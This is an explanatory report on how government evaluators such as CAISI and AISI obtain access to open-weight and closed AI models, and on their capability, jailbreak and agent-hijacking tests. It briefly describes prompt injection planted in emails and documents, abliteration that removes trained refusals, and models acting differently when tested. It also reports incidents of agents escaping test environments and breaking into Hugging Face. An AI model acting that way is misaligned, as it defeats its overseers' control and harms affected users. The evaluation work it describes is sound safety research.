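# Open-weight AI models as a testing ground for government evaluators

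## State evaluators, open weights and levels of access

Several governments now run state evaluators, technical bodies that test advanced AI models. These evaluators measure how well a model can write software or break into computers, what it refuses to do, and how easily an attacker can turn it against its user. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The strongest models they test are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the developer's service or one it authorises. Other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models, so a government can test them without asking the developer. It is less clear how much independence this gives a government, and whether what it learns from open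 models helps it test closed ones.

CAISI worked under both sets of conditions in a single test in the summer of 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared an open-weight model, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released on 16 June, with closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI staff downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and ran it on their own cloud servers, sending nothing to Z.ai's service. They could reach the closed models only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send text to a model and receive its replies. To measure the full ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, they used versions with the surrounding filters switched off, which are not available to the public. The public cannot get any version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offers to selected organisations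 for defensive security work, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. CAISI therefore depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models, while Z.ai had no say in the testing of GLM-5.2.

### The evaluators and their tests

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It recently changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page gives its current mandate, but its published assessments carry the older name. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons. It assesses both American systems and those of "adversaries". The federal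 framework for testing frontier models is also voluntary. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Britain's AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that closed models have led on its tests throughout that time. AISI belongs to an international network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations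 driven forward* announced that the members had replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science" and made the UK its coordinator.

A state evaluator also depends on its own government, even when model weights are public. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the American centre's staff now report informally to a White House office. In November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report of a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials. An evaluator in this position can download any open-weight model without the public learning anything from its work.

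State evaluators run three broad kinds of test. A capability test measures how much a model can do when evaluators try hard to get the most out of it, an effort they call elicitation. For example, CAISI's assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. CAISI wanted the filters off because a model that refuses a task scores the same as one that cannot do it.

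Refusals are part of what a safety test measures. CAISI gave each model 30 openly malicious requests, first in plain words and then using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) worked best on that model. It recorded how often the model complied and how much useful detail its answers contained. It also tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. In a simulated office, CAISI planted an attacker's instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents that the agent read while working for someone else. CAISI left the closed models' public safeguards on for these tests because it wanted to measure the protection an ordinary user gets.

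A bias test checks whether a model's answers on contested subjects favour a government, a party or a group of people. NIST gives its centre, CAISI, the related task of assessing "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' systems, along with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. The clause covers only foreign systems. CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 covered capability, security and safeguards but did not include a bias test.

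### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Developers protect a model with two kinds of safeguards. They train model-level safeguards into the weights, so that the model refuses to help with, for example, a nerve agent. System-level safeguards are separate from the model and run by its host. They consist of filters, classifiers that scan requests and replies for dangerous content, and staff who monitor accounts and ban abusers.

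Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets its trained refusals but not the filters that run on the developer's servers. People who host the model can add their own filters, but nobody can make them do so. According to AISI, monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which ends when the weights are published. Someone who holds the weights can also often remove the trained refusals easily. One method is "abliteration", which edits the weights to remove the internal pattern behind refusals.

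In CAISI's capability tests, every model, open or closed, kept its trained refusals and ran without system-level safeguards. GLM-5.2 came without them, and the American models had theirs switched off. In the safety tests, GLM-5.2 still had no safeguards, as it would for anyone who downloads it, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 ran with the ones their developers use for the public. Because of this difference, the safety scores give a fair picture of what a misuser would face with each model, but they cannot show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably.

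CAISI also did not test Z.ai's own service, which it warned might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. Testing the downloaded model cannot show whether it would, because the download does not include any filters Z.ai runs. CAISI chose not to test any model whose trained refusals had been removed, and for that reason it called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily GLM-5.2 could be misused. It could have removed GLM-5.2's refusals itself, but for a closed model it would have needed the developer to provide a "helpful-only" version, one without the training that teaches a model to refuse.

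### Five levels of access

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box test reads or changes its internal parameters or activity. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places "grey-box" access between the two. With grey-box access, the developer exposes some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further) on data the evaluator chooses. Five practical levels of access matter for a government.

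| Level | What the evaluator can do | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Black-box tests, with every safeguard on and the usual limits on use | The developer, by closing the account or by changing or retiring the model |
| Service with safeguards off | Black-box tests of what the model can do when no filter steps in | The developer, by restoring the filters |
| Access before release | Tests at whatever depth the developer allows, before the public has the model | The developer, by shortening the period or offering none |
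| White-box access | Reading the model's internal activity, altering it, and fine-tuning towards any objective | The developer |
| Possession of the weights | Black-box and white-box tests on the evaluator's own machines, for as long as it likes | Nobody, once the evaluator has its copy |

Access through the public service is the weakest basis for a capability test. Safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and limits on the number of queries may keep an evaluator from running enough attempts for a statistically sound result, as Charnock and colleagues point out. The developer can also replace the model under the same name, and then no one can repeat the experiment.

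Switching the safeguards off removes the first difficulty, but the evaluator still cannot see inside the model. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so the outcome depends on their skill at elicitation. Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks and backdoors. Access to the model's written reasoning helps somewhat, because it can show whether the model failed at a task or declined it.

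Access before release describes when an evaluator sees a model, while the other levels describe how much of it the evaluator sees. An evaluator with early access may still see only the model's replies. Early access lets a developer act on a bad result before the public has the model, but the evaluation is usually rushed. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had one week with each of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They write that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, asks for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If the period is long, however, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that the evaluator did not see.

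White-box access lets an evaluator look at activations, the numbers that pass through a model's layers as it processes a prompt, and gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would alter the result. Researchers can use these to search for weaknesses directly instead of guessing at prompts. Developers have reasons to limit this access. Charnock and colleagues note that even next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that fuller access raises the risk that an outsider could reconstruct part of the weights. They think developers can manage the risk by letting evaluators work on site or through an API that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. So far few have done so. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes white-box access as "highly limited" and outside access in general as left to developers' discretion.

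When a developer gives evaluators more access than the public has, an access agreement normally sets the terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, lists four subjects for the agreement: access rights, the handling of confidential information, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection for its work. It also warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records can undermine the assessment. An agreement can make a developer's cooperation more predictable, but a company that signed voluntarily can decline to sign the next one.

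Evaluators who have the weights need no such contract. According to AISI, one benefit of open models is that providers cannot change or withdraw them, and one danger is that developers permanently lose the ability to withdraw a model or improve its safeguards.

An evaluator that self-hosts a model (runs downloaded weights on servers it owns or rents) has to do set-up work that the developer's service would otherwise handle. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of the full version's 16, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. To rule out set-up mistakes, it checked that it could reproduce the scores Z.ai had reported on two public tests. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, because scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An evaluator that self-hosts still relies on the developer's published instructions,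 and its own errors can be mistaken for weaknesses in the model.

### What a developer can withhold

A developer can withhold four things from a government: the model, the timing, the safeguard settings, and information about training. Charnock and colleagues use three headings, which are model access, information and time. Safeguard settings should have a separate heading because CAISI's American comparison depended on them.

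Publishing a model's weights gives evaluators the complete model, but a developer can stop publishing them, and its government can intervene. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen models without weights, although Qwen had been among the most downloaded open-weight families in the world. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Under the draft, "world-leading" language models could face restrictions on deployment abroad. Neither step affects copies that evaluators already hold, but the next model may never be available to download.

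Once a model's weights are public, an evaluator can spend a month or a year testing it without a release deadline, but the developer still decides when that work can start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the model's weights because of cybersecurity risk. AISI had to postpone a like-for-like test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, until the weights came out. A government that can test a model only after its weights are public also cannot warn anyone before release.

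Having a model's weights gives evaluators control over almost all safeguard settings, because a downloaded model has no filter around it and they can remove its trained refusals. They don't control the safeguards on the developer's own service, which may be how most people use the model.

Information about training does not come with the weights. Charnock and colleagues list what a developer could disclose: the topics it left out of the training data, the share of the data with dangerous uses, how it selected and cleaned the material, and what it did to make the model safe. These details help an evaluator guess what a model may have learned and where to look. Writers disagree on whether "white-box" access includes them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a framework for investigating AI incidents, defines white-box access as having the training data and the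 pipeline that produced the model as well as its weights. By that definition, someone who downloads GLM-5.2 has only partial white-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts training data in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, which evaluators may have or lack whatever their access to the model itself. The separate category suits open-weight models better, because they give evaluators complete access to the internals but almost no information about how those internals were produced.

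Without a model's training data, outside evaluators cannot be sure whether it saw the questions in a public benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) during training. They can avoid this problem with a held-out benchmark, which they keep private so that models cannot train on it. CAISI built one called PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai and CAISI used different tasks and settings, so the difference does not prove that GLM-5.2 had trained on the public questions.

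## What the record shows about access to closed models

State evaluators have depended on developers' consent for access to closed models since the first such institutes opened in 2023. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta made a non-binding agreement to let governments test their next models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had still not given Britain's institute a model to test before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. The next month, 16 companies signed safety commitments at a second summit in Seoul, according to Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. Governments there agreed to share what their institutes learned about testing, but developers were still not required to provide models.

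The first formal contracts came from the United States. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. The British and American institutes then tested models together before release, starting in late 2024 with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST still lists these joint tests among CAISI's work. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as CAISI, which later renegotiated both agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The change of government therefore altered the terms of access even though the companies were still willing.

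### Testing agreements in the United States

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI staff can evaluate models before public release, keep testing them afterwards, and do other research with the companies. Staff from other parts of government can take part through a task force on AI and national security, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

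According to NIST, developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This let CAISI run the closed models in its GLM-5.2 comparison without their filters. Those models kept their trained refusals, and NIST did not specify whether "removed" ever covers these.

The agreements are voluntary, and NIST says they benefit both sides. The government learns what the models can do and how American developers compare with foreign ones, and the developers get test results they can use to improve their products.

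### Claude Mythos and the governments that asked for it

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of governments competing for access to a closed model. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said its hacking abilities were too dangerous for a public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a small group of mostly American companies so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software first.

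Britain's AISI had access to Mythos Preview from the start and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) cites this result in arguing for European regulation.

The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesperson, said in May that the Commission had tried for weeks to get Anthropic's model without success. OpenAI, by contrast, was sharing GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for security work, with the Commission's AI Office and with European governments and businesses. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic had also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

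Senior Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to press their case, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on reports by Bloomberg and CNBC. Anthropic may not have been free to agree. Washington had already cited national security to block some of the company's attempts to widen the programme, and Anthropic held that it needed American clearance before giving any foreign government access. The visit seemed to work, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

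Less than two weeks later the US government intervened again. Anthropic had just released Mythos 5 and a more heavily safeguarded public version, Fable 5. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, wrote that Washington ordered both models offline worldwide three days after the public release, citing a claimed jailbreak. IT Pro later described the order as a temporary export restriction that in effect banned foreign users. Foreign customers lost access in both accounts, but the accounts differ on what happened to American customers. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Washington eased the ban about two weeks later for some "trusted" American firms. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA's invitation had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

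On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners but did not give it to Britain's AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it that same week, so the refusal concerned one company and one model. AISI said in a published letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

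Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had judged them secure. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

The British government got the policy reversed through diplomacy. On 12 October its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, reports that Britain had worked closely with Washington to keep its access, and that Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped the talks. Narayan did not say whether AISI now had Mythos 5.1. Asked how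 long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also includes this remark.

Reports of these disputes show only the United States and Britain testing closed frontier models before release. The EU's AI Office received GPT-5.5-Cyber from OpenAI, but the Commission has announced no evaluation of it. ENISA was invited to join a programme for strengthening defences rather than for independent testing, and nothing came of the invitation for at least a month. This record contains no comparable test by eight of the ten members of the international network of evaluators, including the EU. Any of the eight can still test a closed model after release as an ordinary customer, with every safeguard on.

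### What European law lets the Commission demand

The EU is the only government in these disputes with legal power to require access. During the Mythos dispute, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it received the model, if needed, once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August 2026. The Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

Under Article 91, the Commission can first require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can serve many uses, to produce documents showing that the provider complies with the law. The Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for wrong or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, meaning dangers serious enough to affect the Union as a whole, particularly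 after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

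This power would reach further than any voluntary agreement, because a company cannot simply decline. But the provision does not mention model weights or versions with the safeguards switched off, so the Commission would have to argue that "further appropriate technical means" include them. The Act applies to companies that place their models on the European market, so a company that offers a model only to American partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, could argue that the Act does not cover it. The power belongs to the Commission, so a member state's own institute cannot use it to obtain a model.

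So far the Commission has publicly used only the first step. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, and says the AI Office called them "simple" requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, evaluations by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

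On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first requests and that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, although the law requires companies to report them. Virkkunen said that formal investigations could follow.

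The Commission is also preparing to test models itself. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In an extreme case, the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, which gives a company some reason to cooperate before it receives a formal demand. But by early December the Commission had not announced an evaluation under Article 92, and it is unclear how quickly it could enforce one against an unwilling company.

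### Outside evaluators inside the companies

While Britain was trying to recover its access, the largest American developers were promising to give private evaluators much deeper access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

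The argument for such "embedded" evaluators is that tests of the finished model come too late and cover too little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. A model can do serious harm while the company is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. And a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo, a research organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, points out that testing the final model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, because the attack happened much earlier in development. A government that tests only finished models, open or closed, would also miss harm that occurs during development.

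On 29 September, leaders of major American AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. President Trump used it to encourage companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article in Formosa Deportiva. The companies choose the evaluator and negotiate the terms.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that relationship alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic also gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic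 grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expected the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security thought such openness was rare and hoped other companies would follow.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what it offered them: versions of models saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers responsible. The terms vary considerably between the four:

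| Assessor | Work agreed with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, looking for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control |
| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Goodfire | Analysis of model internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some results published |

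Apollo Research and Transluce published their conditions in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may tell readers so.

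Critics thought this gave assessors less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to staff at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's September pledge.

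In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

None of these assessors is a government body, but the pledges could still help government evaluators, because the reports will contain evidence about training and internal use that no downloaded or purchased model provides. On 27 November the AI Office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants* includes questions about how long evaluators should stay, what they should see, and on what grounds a company may delay or censor a report. OpenAI and its assessors have just settled the same questions in private negotiations.

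### Depth, speed and the risk of withdrawal

Voluntary access has so far produced more thorough tests of closed models than legal powers have. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for a trial assessment of whether AI agents might act against the companies using them internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator demanding access to an unreleased model would first have to establish that the law applied to that model.

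Evaluators also get access faster when the developer consents. AISI could test GPT-6 Astra before its public release because OpenAI wanted it to. The Commission began asking for access to Mythos in the spring, gained its enforcement powers in August, and was still sending questions in November. A cooperative developer can also switch off its filters and explain odd results, while a reluctant one might supply only what the law requires.

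Developers describe outside testing as something to use selectively. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and supply expertise "in appropriate contexts". Under that approach, the developer does the main risk assessment and decides when an outsider would help. That may suit a company that wants a second opinion, but a government also needs to know about models the developer would prefer not to show.

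The more serious weakness is that access can end for reasons unrelated to testing. Anthropic gave AISI no explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to Bloomberg. Washington then interfered with years of cooperation between an ally and the companies. Britain regained access within about six weeks of the model's launch, but it has close ties with Washington, and Bloomberg describes AISI as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. A smaller country would have much less bargaining power. Even the Commission, which represents 27 states, could not get Mythos for ENISA by asking.

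Evaluators keep any weights they have downloaded, but under the voluntary arrangements AISI and CAISI cannot know whether they will get access to the next closed model.

### Researchers without an agreement

Most university researchers and smaller national institutes have no access agreement, so they use closed models under the public terms of service. In 2024 those terms often prohibited the tests that matter most for safety. The essay *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney among the companies whose terms barred research into weaknesses such as jailbreaks. The companies meant these clauses to deter malicious users, but the wording also covered well-meaning researchers.

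The terms discouraged research but did not stop it. Independent researchers found, for example, that safety measures often failed in languages with little training data. A public body, however, can hardly build a testing programme on breaking a supplier's contract. The essay describes practice in 2024, and companies revise their terms often, so the current wording may differ.

One remedy is a "safe harbor", a promise by the developer not to punish research done in good faith. Security researchers who look for flaws in ordinary software already have some similar protections. Rumman Chowdhury called for more legal protection for outside AI evaluators at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She added that their work is harder than software testing because an AI system can give different answers to the same input and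 the causes of a harm are difficult to trace. Evaluators who download a model avoid a service's terms altogether, although open-weight models have their own licences.

### What companies and governments leave unpublished

Almost everything known about refusals comes from leaks or from officials who complained publicly. The Financial Times and Bloomberg first reported the two British cases, and British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1. The Commission spoke publicly about Mythos, perhaps because it hoped that publicity would help. If a government asked privately and received nothing, the public would not know, so there have probably been more refusals than have been reported. Secrecy could also hide successful tests by other governments.

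NIST has described the purposes of CAISI's agreements with developers, but its announcements do not include the text. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcements how long CAISI gets with each model, how many queries it may run, or whether a developer can review or block a result. If CAISI does not publish a finding, they also cannot tell whether it chose not to or was unable to.

CAISI has published only a small part of its work on closed models. Several of its public assessments concern DeepSeek's open-weight models, which anyone can download to check the results. Most of its more than 40 evaluations under agreements remain private. Apollo asked OpenAI for the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and considers this right essential to the pilot. NIST did not mention such a right for CAISI in its announcement.

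## Capability tests governments have run on downloaded models

Between September 2025 and July 2026, CAISI published four capability assessments of Chinese open-weight models. In the summer of 2026, AISI published its first public comparison of open and closed models on cyberattack. Both institutes measured how far the open models trailed the best closed ones. In 2026 both reported this as a capability gap, the number of months between the release of a frontier model and the later release of an open model with similar scores. AISI treats the gap as preparation time for defenders, who can use the strongest closed models to fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

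### CAISI's assessments from DeepSeek R1 to GLM-5.2

CAISI published its first assessment on 30 September 2025, after President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). The assessment used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The lead was widest in software engineering and cyberattack, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

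Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". The scores in a table that CAISI published in December support his claim on software and hacking, but much less on academic knowledge. The table accompanied an assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November, and compared that model with the earlier ones. All figures are percentages of tasks solved.

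| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
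| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |

V3.1 scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro and slightly higher than Opus 4 on GPQA, but it solved only slightly more than half as many Cybench tasks as GPT-5. Kimi K2 Thinking showed the same pattern. It scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA and both mathematics tests, and slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT 2025, but it trailed GPT-5 on software and hacking, even though GPT-5 was three months older. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on V3.1, and the two scored the same on Cybench.

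By the spring of 2026 the older knowledge and mathematics tests barely separated strong models, and CAISI had moved to a largely new set. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, used nine benchmarks in five domains: cyberattack, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held-out benchmarks: PortBench, CAISI's own program-rewriting test, and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's set of abstract puzzles. Only a limited number of outside parties may have seen the semi-private part. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

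CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release. In overall ability, it rated GLM-5.2 on par with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (released in December 2025), and in cyber ability, on par with Opus 4.6 (February 2026). GLM-5.2 therefore came out about six months after the model it matched overall and four months after the one it matched on cyber. In the next table, the figures for GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 and ARC-AGI-2 come from the May assessment, and the rest from July.

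| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | – | 21.4 | – | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32 | 39.3 | 32 | 46 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 43.8 | 41.7 | 41 | 60 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.6 | 75.3 | 73 | 79 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46 | – | – | 63 | – | 79 | – |
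| FrontierScience | 73.5 | 74.5 | 74 | 72 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90.4 | 91.4 | 87 | 91 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 90 | 92 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 93 | 95 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
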